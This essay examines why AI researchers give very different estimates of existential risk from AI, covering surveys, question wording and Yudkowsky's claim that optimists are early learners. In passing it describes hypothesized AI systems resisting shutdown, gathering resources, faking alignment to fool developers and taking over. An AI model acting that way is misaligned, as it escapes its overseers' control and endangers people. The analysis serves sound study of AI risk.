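# Why researchers who know the AI risk arguments give such different estimates, and whether experience makes them more pessimistic

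## How far apart are the estimates, and are they answers to the same question?

AI researchers disagree about whether AI could destroy humanity, and they often state their estimates as probabilities. Some who have studied the question for years put the probability above 95 percent. Others who know the same arguments put it at a small fraction of 1 percent, or say that any figure would be a wild guess.

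The argument these researchers are judging begins with the fact that several companies are trying to build AI systems more capable than people at almost every mental task. Programmers train such a system by adjusting it repeatedly until its behavior scores well. They do not write its aims themselves, and a good score does not reveal what the system will pursue when it meets problems that the training never covered. Almost any aim gives a capable system reasons to gather resources and to keep people from switching it off. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes a version of this step from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies today's systems. Hinton says that even without a malicious user, an AI may arrive at subgoals that make it "want to get rid of people". By then people may be too far behind the system to correct it.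 Engineers usually learn from their failures, but Grey and Segerie (2025) note in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter, that nobody can learn from a failure that humanity does not recover from.

*Alignment* is the technical problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend, including in situations they did not train it on. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. A disaster that struck a tenth of the world's population would not qualify if the survivors could rebuild. *P(doom)* is a half-joking name for a person's own probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. There is no agreed standard for what counts as doom or when it has to happen.

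### The named estimates

Most of the well-known figures come from interviews and social media posts, and they often lose context or change when repeated. Grey and Segerie took their list partly from Wikipedia and partly from PauseAI, a campaign group, and gave no dates for the entries. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone above 10 percent "within the next decade". A few lines later she restates this as a chance of destruction by 2030, shortening his ten years to about four. Hinton once attributed 99.999 percent certainty to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist. Yudkowsky's organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, denied it in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an online supplement to the book he wrote with Nate Soares,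 and added that such a figure "would constitute an insane degree of confidence".

News reports from 2026 date the estimates more clearly. In September, Scribner (2026) collected several figures for the news site Axios in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), on the Chinese portal 凤凰网, covered Hinton's interview with The Guardian, and EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* covered an October talk by a former Google DeepMind researcher. The table gives a recent dated figure for each person where one exists, with the event and time span as the person or the report described them.

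| Person | Estimate | Event and time span | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom", no time span | reported September 2026 | Scribner |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | above 95% | Extinction, no time span | reported September 2026 | Shendruk |
| Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety | above 80% | "Doom", no time span | 2023 | *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* |
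| Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | 46% | Humanity's future irreversibly damaged within 10 years of powerful AI | 2023 | *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* |
| Paul Christiano | 20% | Most humans dead within 10 years of powerful AI | 2023 | *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* |
| Alex Turner | one in three | AI kills humanity within 10 years | October 2026 | EconoTimes |
| Yoshua Bengio, Turing Award winner | about 20% | It "turns out catastrophic", no time span | 2023 | *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* |
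| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Extinction in the coming decades | October 2026 | 凤凰网 |
| Evan Hubinger | above 10% | AI kills all humans within 10 years | September 2026 | Shendruk |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | no number | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | reported September 2026 | Scribner |

LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Hinton and Bengio. The three have similar training and standing, and all appear in the lower half of the table, but their estimates still differ a good deal, though it is hard to say by how much. Grey and Segerie list LeCun at below 0.01 percent, but his own comparison with nuclear war is less precise. Someone who put the chance of a nuclear holocaust at several percent could agree with it and still give AI far more than 0.01 percent.

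Hinton's estimates are also hard to compare with other people's. In 2024 he gave a personal estimate of more than 50 percent for the existential threat. In August 2026 he told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess", and gave 10 to 20 percent. He repeated that range to The Guardian in October, but said he was not making a prediction. He compared it to hearing that a car has a 10 percent chance of rolling over, which is enough to stop a person from getting in. Hinton uses a figure like this to convey how seriously to take the danger, and does not intend it for comparison with someone else's to the nearest ten points.

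Others have given ranges so wide that they amount to declining to give an estimate. Jan Leike, who now helps lead alignment research at Anthropic, accepted the range "more than 10 percent and less than 90 percent" when an interviewer proposed it in 2023. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2011, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%."

### The survey of AI researchers

A list of famous names cannot show how opinion is distributed in the field, because reporters seek out people with striking views. The main source for that is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace and her research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported the 2023 wave in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in 2025. Results from the 2024 wave are hard to find, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* on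 the survey's methods lists them only as "coming soon". Kauk (2026) still used the 2023 data in November 2026, when he compared human answers with those of 241 AI models in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

Grace and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people, every author they could reach who had published in the previous year at six leading AI research venues. They paid respondents about $50 and described the topic as the future of AI progress, without mentioning risk. They received 2,778 replies, a 15 percent response rate. Each respondent who reached the end got one of three extinction questions at random. Separately, the survey team asked nearly everyone to assume that machines will exist that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"), and to divide 100 percent among long-run outcomes from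 extremely good to extremely bad.

| What the question asked about | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human *inability to control* advanced AI causing the same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing the same *within the next 100 years* | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
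| An extremely bad long-run outcome, "e.g. human extinction", assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. On the general question, in the first row, Kauk found that the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent. The headline that researchers put the risk at 5 percent correctly reports the median but leaves out how widely their answers varied.

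In the second row, respondents asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave higher probabilities on average than those asked about extinction from AI in general. One person answering both questions consistently could not do this, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction. The two means differ by 3.2 points, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, so the wording is a better explanation than chance. Perhaps the mention of lost control brought a concrete path to disaster to mind. Some respondents may also have read the question as conditional, and estimated how likely extinction would be *if* people could not control AI.

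The hundred-year limit, by contrast, lowered the mean by only 1.8 points, a difference that chance could produce in samples of this size. Researchers may think that any catastrophe would come within the century, or they may not have paid much attention to the deadline.

### What the number is a probability of

Scribner observes that some people who give a p(doom) mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of control over society. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers defines the risk only as extinction by AI. The survey's extinction questions also cover severe disempowerment. AI Impacts says it cannot tell how respondents divide their probability between that and everyone dying, but it suspects from their written comments that literal extinction is the smaller part.

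Christiano's two figures show how much an estimate can depend on which outcome it covers. He invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method behind most chatbots, and he stated his conditions more carefully than almost anyone else in the table. He defines powerful AI as AI good enough to make human labor obsolete. He gave a 20 percent chance that most humans die within ten years of someone building it, and a 46 percent chance that humanity has "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" within the same period. Since the first outcome accounts for at most 20 of the 46 points, at least 26 points cover futures in which most people are still alive but have lost something they cannot get back. Neither phrase requires AI to be the direct cause, so a war fought over the new technology could also count. The 20 percent figure also includes outcomes short of extinction, since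 it requires only that most humans die.

Grey and Segerie list Christiano at 46 percent, between Hendrycks and Bengio. Someone compiling estimates about deaths would have listed him at 20 percent, level with Bengio, even though his beliefs are the same.

The estimates are also hard to compare because they cover different time spans. Hubinger and Turner give ten-year figures, Hinton speaks of decades, and Yudkowsky sets no deadline. A researcher who thought dangerous systems were thirty years off could agree completely with Yudkowsky about those systems and still give a ten-year figure near zero. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls that Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who made forecasting a testable skill, has forecasters name a checkable event and a date, then waits for the result. Nobody could check a forecast of human extinction after the event, but the date still matters.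 In a Tetlock project that Harford describes, AI programs put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at less than 0.5 percent by 2030 and less than 5 percent by 2050.

Behind the deadline sits an assumption about whether anyone builds powerful AI in the first place. If a catastrophe requires such AI, then

P(catastrophe by some date) = P(powerful AI early enough) × P(catastrophe, given powerful AI).

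Christiano's figures give only the second factor, the chance of a bad outcome if powerful AI is built. Someone who agreed with him on that but saw only an even chance of anyone building such AI this century would halve both numbers, to 10 percent for mass death and 23 percent for a ruined future. The survey mixes the two kinds of question. Respondents had to judge whether powerful AI would arrive when answering its three extinction questions, but were told to assume it would for the question on long-run outcomes. That assumption should raise the estimates, but that question has the lowest mean of the four. Because the questions also differ in the event they describe and in answer format, the comparison can't isolate the assumption's effect, but it gives no sign that the assumption causes the high estimates.

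In *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, Yudkowsky's institute calls a single probability "defeatist" and asks for several, one for each response society might choose. A person may give a high p(doom) because they think the world mostly cannot prevent a catastrophe, or because they think it can but won't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two researchers agree the risk is 80 percent if companies carry on as now and 10 percent if governments enforce a long pause. One gives the pause a 75 percent chance, which makes their p(doom) 27.5 percent. The other gives it a 10 percent chance, which makes theirs 73 percent. One looks like an optimist about AI and the other like a pessimist, but their estimates differ only because they disagree about politics. The institute also fears that if most high numbers come from people who expect the world not to act, and listeners take them to mean that action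 is useless, the numbers will help cause the disaster. Turner attached the same kind of condition to his estimate of one in three when he said that it "depends on what we do next".

The institute argues that even 5 percent would be more than enough reason to shut the field down. Its objection does not support the low estimates, and the institute does not intend it to.

### Percentages, odds and people who did not answer

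The largest known effect of wording in this area comes from a study of the general public. Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked some people for the probability of extinction as a percentage, the usual way. They first gave others examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance that lightning kills a person, and then asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The second group's answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower. A drop of six orders of magnitude would turn 5 percent into 1 in 20 million.

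If that happened to AI researchers, the survey's median would mean very little. Grace and colleagues cite the result themselves as a warning, but AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that it carries over. A respondent who believes the chance is one in a million, and who feels bound to type a whole number, will type 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would type 5. Many respondents also gave 10 percent or 50 percent, and nobody supposes they meant one in a million. AI Impacts knows of only one observation of the effect. If a little reflection lowered the high estimates, one would also expect researchers who have thought about the subject at length to give lower numbers than the rest, but they do not.

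These replies are good for the middle and top of the distribution but weaker at the bottom, where AI Impacts accepts that many of the 0s and 1s may stand for something far smaller. The experiment also changed the answer format and the preceding examples at the same time, and someone who has just read about lightning has a very small number in mind. It is unclear which version comes closer to what people believe, and many members of the public may have no settled belief to measure.

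Answer format and question wording also affect AI researchers' estimates. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the chance of high-level machine intelligence by certain years, and the other half for the years by which that chance would reach certain levels. The first group's even-odds date was 34 years away and the second group's was 17. When they asked about automating all *occupations* instead of all *tasks*, the date moved from 2047 to 2116. A factor of two, or even a gap of seven decades, is modest next to a factor of a million, but still large for what looks like the same question.

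Some researchers think the survey's design biases its results. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to questions that tell respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence, because he thinks almost any answer to them can support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that many respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, complaining that the questions about extinction don't name a mechanism. The article also points out that AI Impacts has received funding from groups that campaign on existential risk.

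Part of Dietterich's complaint fits the data poorly. The median is 5 percent with or without the assumption, and half the respondents answered questions about misinformation, inequality and other everyday harms before the survey mentioned extinction. His doubt that the answers reflect careful analysis is harder to dismiss, and Grace does not really contest it. She argues instead that the public used to hear that nobody in the field was worried, and that even rough guesses show this was false.

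AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that worried people answered its survey while unworried people ignored the invitation. The invitation did not hint at the subject. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 percent reached the end, so few respondents quit when extinction came up. Only 10.3 percent described the social impact of smarter-than-human machines as a particular interest, and the median estimate was still 5 percent among people who had barely thought about it.

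That evidence is strong for people who started the survey but much weaker for the 85 percent who never did. Dietterich's opinions, for example, kept him from taking part. AI Impacts mentions a very small poll in which two of twelve people who refused gave a similar reason. It guesses that opinion might account for a tenth of all refusals, doubts that the share is even that high, and concludes that the effect would be slight. But a tenth of the roughly 17,000 researchers who didn't respond is 1,700 people. If all of them would have answered zero, the true median would fall to about the 20th percentile of the answers received, which is probably well under 5 percent. That assumption is extreme and nothing suggests that it holds, but the 5 percent figure is less secure than the size of the sample makes it look.

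### How much of the spread is left

Nonresponse and most of the other problems critics raise about the survey can shift the middle of the distribution, but they can't create the respondents who gave the highest estimates. The 1,321 people who answered the general question read the same sentence, in the same format, in the same few weeks, and their answers still spread from 0 to 70 percent. By a rough calculation from the published means and standard deviations, differences in wording among the three extinction questions account for less than 1 percent of the variance in the answers, and the rest is variation among people who read the same wording.

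Some of that remainder must still be misunderstanding. The general question has no deadline, covers both extinction and disempowerment, and doesn't specify whether powerful AI arrives or how governments behave, so two people can read it and answer different questions. Christiano's view, for example, yields a 46 percent chance of a ruined future, a 20 percent chance of mass death, and a 10 percent chance of mass death if powerful AI has a 50 percent chance of arriving. A gap of that size between two researchers, such as Turner and Hinton in the table, may therefore reflect no disagreement about AI.

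Careful definitions would bring many of the middling estimates closer together but leave Yudkowsky and LeCun about as far apart as they are now. Suppose the two meant the same event, agreed about how dangerous powerful AI would be, and differed only over whether anyone will build it. If Yudkowsky's estimate is above 95 percent and LeCun's is below 0.01 percent, LeCun would have to give powerful AI about one chance in ten thousand of ever existing, which would be a strange belief for the founder of an AI laboratory. The answer format might change the distance between 1 percent and one in a million, but it does not make a person who would otherwise say 5 percent say 95. Different expectations about politics could in principle separate two people by that much, but only if they agreed that the right policy would remove nearly all of the danger and that catastrophe would be nearly certain without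 it.

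## What is the claim that optimists are at an early stage of learning?

Yudkowsky explains the disagreement that remains after terms are carefully defined by saying that optimists are at an early stage of learning. In April 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him about people who had engaged with his arguments, some of them in direct debate with him, and still put the probability of doom far below his. Yudkowsky answered that they were "enacting the ritual of the young optimistic scientist", who starts with no idea of the difficulties, fails, and becomes a grizzled cynic who knows why everything is so hard. He said they were still going through that cycle, while he was "trying to jump ahead to the endpoint". Patel then asked whose view he could most empathize with among people whose estimates were below 50 percent, and Yudkowsky said nobody's.

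According to the *life-cycle account*, researchers with lower risk estimates have not yet encountered the difficulties of alignment, and they will become pessimistic when they do. Patel had asked about everyone whose estimate was far below Yudkowsky's, so the answer applies to people who have worked on alignment for years as well as to beginners.

A minute earlier, Yudkowsky had given a reason why learning more should make estimates more pessimistic. Patel had asked whether his near-zero estimate of humanity's chance of survival allowed for errors in his own model. Yudkowsky granted that the model must contain many errors, but said an error would help only if it happened to make everything work better. He compared this to rocketry, where engineers who misunderstand their rocket rarely find that it flies twice as far on half the fuel. The analogy holds if aligning an AI, like launching a rocket,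 requires many things to go right together. Someone who thinks a wide range of AI designs would be safe enough has less reason to expect most surprises to be bad.

### The argument in the 2022 essay

Yudkowsky had set out the idea more fully in June 2022, in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", an essay of 43 numbered points. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most mental tasks.) Item 37 begins by describing how research usually goes. A young scientist or entrepreneur takes on a problem that is much harder than it looks and ignores warnings from older colleagues. Then the theory turns out to be wrong, the machine keeps breaking, and the public is less eager for the invention than they had hoped. After enough of these setbacks, they become veterans who warn others.

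Yudkowsky doesn't much object to this cycle when people survive their failures. Sometimes a field is so new that it has no veterans to restrain the newcomers' hopes. He mentions the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, whose organizers expected significant progress on machine intelligence in a single summer. Their disappointment did no lasting harm, and it gave the field its first veterans.

Yudkowsky expects the first major failure of AI more capable than people to kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it or warn the next group. Until then, their work would look to researchers like the hopeful early stage of any other project, with no veterans to contradict them and no proof that things will go badly. He therefore tells them to take up the veteran's outlook now, because a failure would come too late to correct their optimism. This raises a separate problem about how to treat a change of mind that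 one can foresee.

Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, and that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failures won't force them to solve it in time. But he thinks researchers can still learn something before that try. For instance, they can build small models of alignment failures and work toward standards for understanding a system's inner workings that nobody can meet yet. If he is right, alignment researchers can gain experience without a catastrophe.

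Yudkowsky's essay contains a reply. He expects many problems of highly capable systems not to show up in weaker ones, such as a system learning to look aligned in order to fool its developers. If he is right, a researcher could spend ten years on failures in weak systems and still be a novice about the failures that matter. The two men therefore disagree about what counts as experience, which makes the account hard to test.

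The website of Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, has a version of the essay, last updated in May 2025, with a shortened final part. This version omits the passage about young scientists. It keeps another explanation of misplaced hope, that almost everyone in AI safety is there to work on problems "on which they can appear to succeed", and adds a new one, that AI developers' immediate incentives don't make them face the harder problems. Yudkowsky probably still held the idea in the omitted passage, because he returned to it in a book later that year.

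### Four claims in one

The life-cycle account combines four claims:

- Researchers' estimates of the risk rise as they learn more about alignment.
- The rise comes from running into real technical difficulties.
- Researchers disagree mainly because they are at different stages of learning.
- The view that people hold at the end of the process is correct.

Any of these could be true while the others are false. Estimates could rise for reasons unrelated to technical work. Christiano, for example, writes that in 2019 he thought humanity had about a 50-50 chance of rising to the challenge of a new problem with very large stakes, and that COVID then lowered his confidence. Technical difficulties could also make some researchers more pessimistic without changing the average estimate, if as many others found their part of the problem easier than they had feared.

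Even if everyone's estimates rose steadily with experience, that would not show that researchers disagree because they are at different stages of learning. Suppose one researcher starts at 5 percent and another at 60 percent, and ten years of work adds ten points to each estimate. They would still be 55 points apart. Experience can explain the spread only if the rise it causes is large compared with the differences between researchers when they start.

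Experienced people can also converge on a mistake. When a researcher has failed at a problem for twenty years, it is hard to tell how much of the failure is due to the problem and how much to their methods. MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an AI that would let people shut it down, and Yudkowsky considers that route to safety unworkable. Christiano thinks the failure is not much evidence, because society has spent very little effort on alignment in total and he doubts that MIRI could have made significant progress on most of the problems that established fields solve routinely. He also thinks Yudkowsky slides from doubting that a problem is easy to doubting that anyone will solve it. The ordinary life cycle supports only the first doubt. A veteran engineer who warns that a bridge will be late and over budget does not usually mean that nobody will finish it.

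A pessimist could also be right without having learned about the dangers from experience. Two items after the passage on young scientists, Yudkowsky writes that he worked out the dangers without anyone prompting him, and that he does not know how to teach others to do this. If he differs from other researchers because of a rare ability, they will not reach his view just by working longer.

Anyone who wants to test the account first has to define experience. LeCun has worked on neural networks for decades, and by that measure he is as experienced as anyone. But the account concerns the difficulties of alignment, and its defenders can fairly say that making systems more capable doesn't teach a person about them. Years of full-time alignment work would be a better measure, as would the number of alignment projects someone has tried and abandoned. Either would work, as long as the tester chooses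 it before seeing anyone's estimate.

| What the account predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| People with more alignment experience give higher estimates | Estimates stay flat or fall as experience increases |
| The same person's estimate rises over years of work | As many people move down as up, or people who do no alignment work move up just as much |
| People who grow more pessimistic give technical difficulty as the reason | They mostly cite the speed of AI progress, politics or the conduct of companies |
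| Veterans' estimates lie closer together than novices' | Veterans disagree as widely as novices do |

A higher average risk estimate among alignment researchers would be weak support, since it would also appear if worried people were more likely to enter the field. The prediction about spread tests the claim about stages most directly, because if people disagree mainly because some have learned more than others, those who have learned the most should mostly agree. The test is imperfect because veterans who talk mainly to each other might also come to agree. None of the four predictions would show that the veterans are right about AI, even if it came true.

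### From young scientists to a young field

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Yudkowsky and Soares apply the idea to whole fields. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site, quotes their view that it is "normal for a scientific community to be overly optimistic in the early days", and that AI scientists are "in denial" about how hard alignment is. The book's eleventh chapter is titled "An Alchemy, Not a Science", according to its *Resources for Chapter 11* page.

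Yudkowsky and Soares explain the comparison in an online supplement, on a page called *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* In the year 1100 many alchemists had plans for turning lead into gold, but none was going to work, and having half a dozen plans did not improve the odds. Specialists can now convert tiny amounts, using atomic physics that no alchemist knew. Fields usually mature through trial and error. Early submarines, for example, often crashed, flooded or exploded, and engineers learned from the losses. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI alignment can't mature this way. They also argue, as the 2022 essay did not, that even if humanity could go back to the week before an AI catastrophe, experts still would not know what the AI had been thinking. To complete the life cycle, survivors would also need a theory that explained what had gone wrong.

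Another page, *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, treats the disagreement itself as a sign that the field is immature. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award, but Hinton and Bengio warn about superintelligence while LeCun dismisses the danger. By contrast, the page says, roughly 100 out of 100 Manhattan Project scientists would have agreed that global thermonuclear war risked catastrophe. A field's immaturity usually protects the public, because physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter could not have built a bomb. The page argues that this protection is missing in AI because companies can "grow" powerful systems without understanding them.

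The nuclear comparison is loose, because engineers design bombs to destroy cities and the danger is obvious without a theory, while the dispute over AI is about what a system might do against its designers' wishes. The figure of 100 out of 100 is also a guess about how people would have answered. Still, it is hard to think of a mature branch of engineering whose leading figures disagree this much about whether their product could kill everyone.

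Christiano would not dispute that the field is young, but he concludes from this that "we mostly don't know how hard the problem is", and that the problem may well be very hard. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a first attempt will almost certainly fail. Experts in an immature field would disagree whichever conclusion was right, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the disagreement does not establish their thesis. They tell readers to judge the arguments, and call any explanation of why experts disagree "an afterthought".

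The alchemy comparison also weakens the link between experience and pessimism. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, a third page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares mention that Isaac Newton spent decades on fruitless alchemical research. By the logic of the 2022 essay, failure should have made him a cynic much sooner. Alchemy evidently gave him so little clear feedback that he could keep going. If alignment is like alchemy in this way, researchers can spend whole careers on it without growing more pessimistic. An optimist with twenty years' experience then wouldn't count against the theory, but finding that experienced researchers are more pessimistic wouldn't support it much either.

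The same page describes a contractor who has never built a bridge and puts the chance of obstacles at 20 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares would not trust that figure, though they might believe a veteran with years of records who said that one project in five overran. In this story, experience makes an estimate more reliable but not higher. They then offer several more psychological explanations for what AI companies are doing, but say that not all of them seem necessary.

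### Can any optimist count against it?

The obvious objection is that this account explains opponents' beliefs by their state of mind, and can do so for any opponent. It can attribute a newcomer's optimism to not having met the difficulties yet, and the optimism of someone with ten years' experience to not having met the *real* difficulties, with her continued optimism taken as proof. "Experienced" then simply means "pessimistic", and no survey could find an experienced optimist. An opponent could tell a similar story about despair, in which a researcher's first approach fails, he decides that nothing can work, and someone more patient later finds a way around the obstacle.

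In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar criticism of the wider case in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They have a stake in the matter because they wrote the essay for their AI company, Mechanize. They open it by reporting that critics say their work will destroy the world.

Defenders can reply that people can accept the case for danger without the life-cycle account. In the 2022 essay, the account comes after 36 items about strategy and technology. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the arguments matter, "not someone's bias toward optimism or pessimism". Anyone confident of a disputed view also has to explain why capable people reject it, so LeCun has to explain Hinton's disagreement just as Yudkowsky has to explain LeCun's. This is a fair defense of the case for danger, but it doesn't test whether the life-cycle account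 explains why estimates differ, which is what Patel had asked about.

A defender could also say that nobody has any experience of superhuman AI, so even veteran alignment researchers are beginners in this respect. That is consistent with the 2022 essay, but it makes Yudkowsky a beginner too. He reports that he was far more hopeful fifteen or twenty years earlier, but no experience with a superhuman system proved him wrong. His view of the endpoint comes from reasoning and from analogy with other fields, and people can dispute both without being naive.

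Christiano is the hardest case for the account. He received a doctorate in learning theory in 2017, then did alignment research at OpenAI, where he came to run the language model alignment team, before moving to the Alignment Research Center (Filan, 2021). His reply to Yudkowsky opens with 19 points of agreement, including that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that no current alignment plan is especially likely to work without a lot of revision. He says that a report from his center describes at least ten difficulties as severe as the roughly twenty technical ones on Yudkowsky's list, and that about half of the ten are not on that list. He has plainly met difficulties, yet in 2023 he still put the chance of most people dying at 20 percent and the chance of a ruined future at 46 percent. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*,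 he estimates that about 10 percent of the future's expected value is at stake, and agrees that this is lower than the estimates of many people who care about AI risk. Because that figure measures something different from the 2023 estimates, it doesn't show whether he later changed his mind.

Christiano also answers the passage about young scientists by disputing that Yudkowsky is the veteran in this exchange. He doesn't think Yudkowsky's claims about how research goes are based on an understanding of the history of science, familiarity with working academic disciplines, or research experience. As evidence, he cites Yudkowsky's predictions that physicists were wrong about the Higgs boson and that real AI would probably come from a small group instead of a large industry. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* makes a related case using old white papers, blog posts and mailing lists,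 and concludes that Yudkowsky's record gives little reason to defer to him.

The record is mixed. Yudkowsky told Patel that he and Christiano had searched hard for a prediction they disagreed on, and had settled on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave it 16 percent and Christiano gave it 8. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. Both men had thought this unlikely, but Yudkowsky had given it twice the probability, which is modest evidence for his judgment. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* counts the forecast among Christiano's missteps but still puts him somewhat ahead overall. The disagreement was about how fast AI would improve, so the result is little evidence about how hard alignment is.

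Like Christiano, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team responded to Yudkowsky's list. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (August 2022) reports their ratings of every item. They largely agreed that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over, and that training an AI on a goal does not make it adopt that goal. But they often accepted an argument as stated and disagreed about how much danger followed from it. In the only comment on the life-cycle passage, a team member mostly rejected it, arguing that humanity is generally cautious and citing drug regulators and overprotective parents. This somewhat misses the point, since inventors can be overconfident even when regulators are cautious. The person who ran the exercise later guessed that the team's opinions had stayed about the same or moved somewhat toward disagreement with the list, but had not repeated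 the exercise to check.

Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told Robert Wiblin in December 2025 that he finds catastrophic misalignment plausible but unlikely. He expects researchers to anticipate the problems, and thinks they can already use trial and error to work on overseeing systems more capable than themselves. He accepts that some risk remains when an AI first becomes able to take over, because its earlier good behavior might not continue.

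Defenders of the claim might say that Christiano and Shah are partway through learning how hard the problem is. Christiano's 46 percent is far above the 5 percent median among AI researchers, perhaps because he has worked on the difficulties. But if he and Shah are at an earlier stage than Yudkowsky, their estimates should keep rising toward his as they work. Yudkowsky gave no date by which that should happen, so defenders who want the claim to be testable will have to supply one.

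## Do people who take on hard technical problems usually start too optimistic?

The life-cycle account relies on the historical generalization that beginners in hard fields usually expect too much. If that is true, a hopeful alignment researcher is probably another example. But most of the evidence concerns people who underestimated how long their work would take or how much it would cost. Estimating danger is a different kind of forecast, and the historical examples of it are fewer and more mixed.

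### Early hopes for AI

Yudkowsky's main example is the field of AI. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for ten people to study machine intelligence at Dartmouth College for two months the following summer. They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions and improve themselves, and they expected a significant advance on at least one such problem. They promised less than people tend to remember, and arguably the promise came true, because Allen Newell and Herbert Simon brought a program that could prove theorems in logic. However, Newell and Simon had done most of the work on it beforehand.

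The boldest forecasts came after this success. In 1958 Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat a reigning champion in a match until 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Some of the most experienced AI researchers stayed very hopeful for a decade because their first programs worked and they had not yet found out how badly the methods would do on larger problems. Disappointment and funding cuts followed, mostly in the 1970s. The life cycle did run its course, but in 1965 there was little sign of veterans turning cynical.

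A few famous quotations can't show what most researchers believed. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, which most often placed it 15 to 25 years ahead. The few public predictions from before 1980 were too early. But Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many people in the early 1970s, and most of them did not expect human-level AI by 2014. Armstrong and Sotala counted his whole survey as one prediction. People who volunteer a date in public are probably more excited than people who fill in a questionnaire, so the quotations exaggerate how hopeful the field was.

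Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from everyone else's, which would suggest that forecasters learn nothing from experience. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) traced this finding to mistakes in building and reading a spreadsheet, and both agreed. The correction doesn't show that experience made anyone more cautious. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) concluded from five case studies, including Dartmouth, that experts are generally overconfident, but experienced pessimists can be overconfident as well as optimists.

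### Reactors, theses and budgets

Hyman Rickover, then a Navy captain, ran the American program to build reactors for submarines. Its Mark I reactor first sustained a chain reaction in the spring of 1953, according to the Naval Submarine League. That June, Rickover (1953) complained in *Admiral Rickover's 'Paper Reactor' memo* about designers who had never built a reactor. He wrote that an "academic" reactor is simple, small, cheap and quick to build, and nobody is building it, while a practical reactor is under construction, behind schedule, expensive and complicated. He thought that builders "speak less and worry more", and that academic designers speak confidently because they don't know what is wrong with their plans.

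He wrote that a typical paper design assumed a ton of uranium fuel would yield at least 10,000 megawatt-days of energy, but nobody had taken a fuel element of that type past 4,000. The same design put the fuel in water at 600 °F, though eight years of work had not produced a metal casing that performed well even at 200 °F. These difficulties were real, but they were later overcome. According to a note to the online edition of the memo, reactors have since passed 60,000 megawatt-days per ton, six times the paper figure, using slightly enriched uranium in hot, high-pressure water.

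Rickover sorted people by whether they were building anything, which is not quite the same as how long they had worked. This is awkward for Yudkowsky, because the engineers who train AI systems are the builders, and a theorist who has never trained one looks like the academic. Yudkowsky could answer that nobody is building an aligned superhuman AI yet, so every plan for one is like a reactor that exists only on paper.

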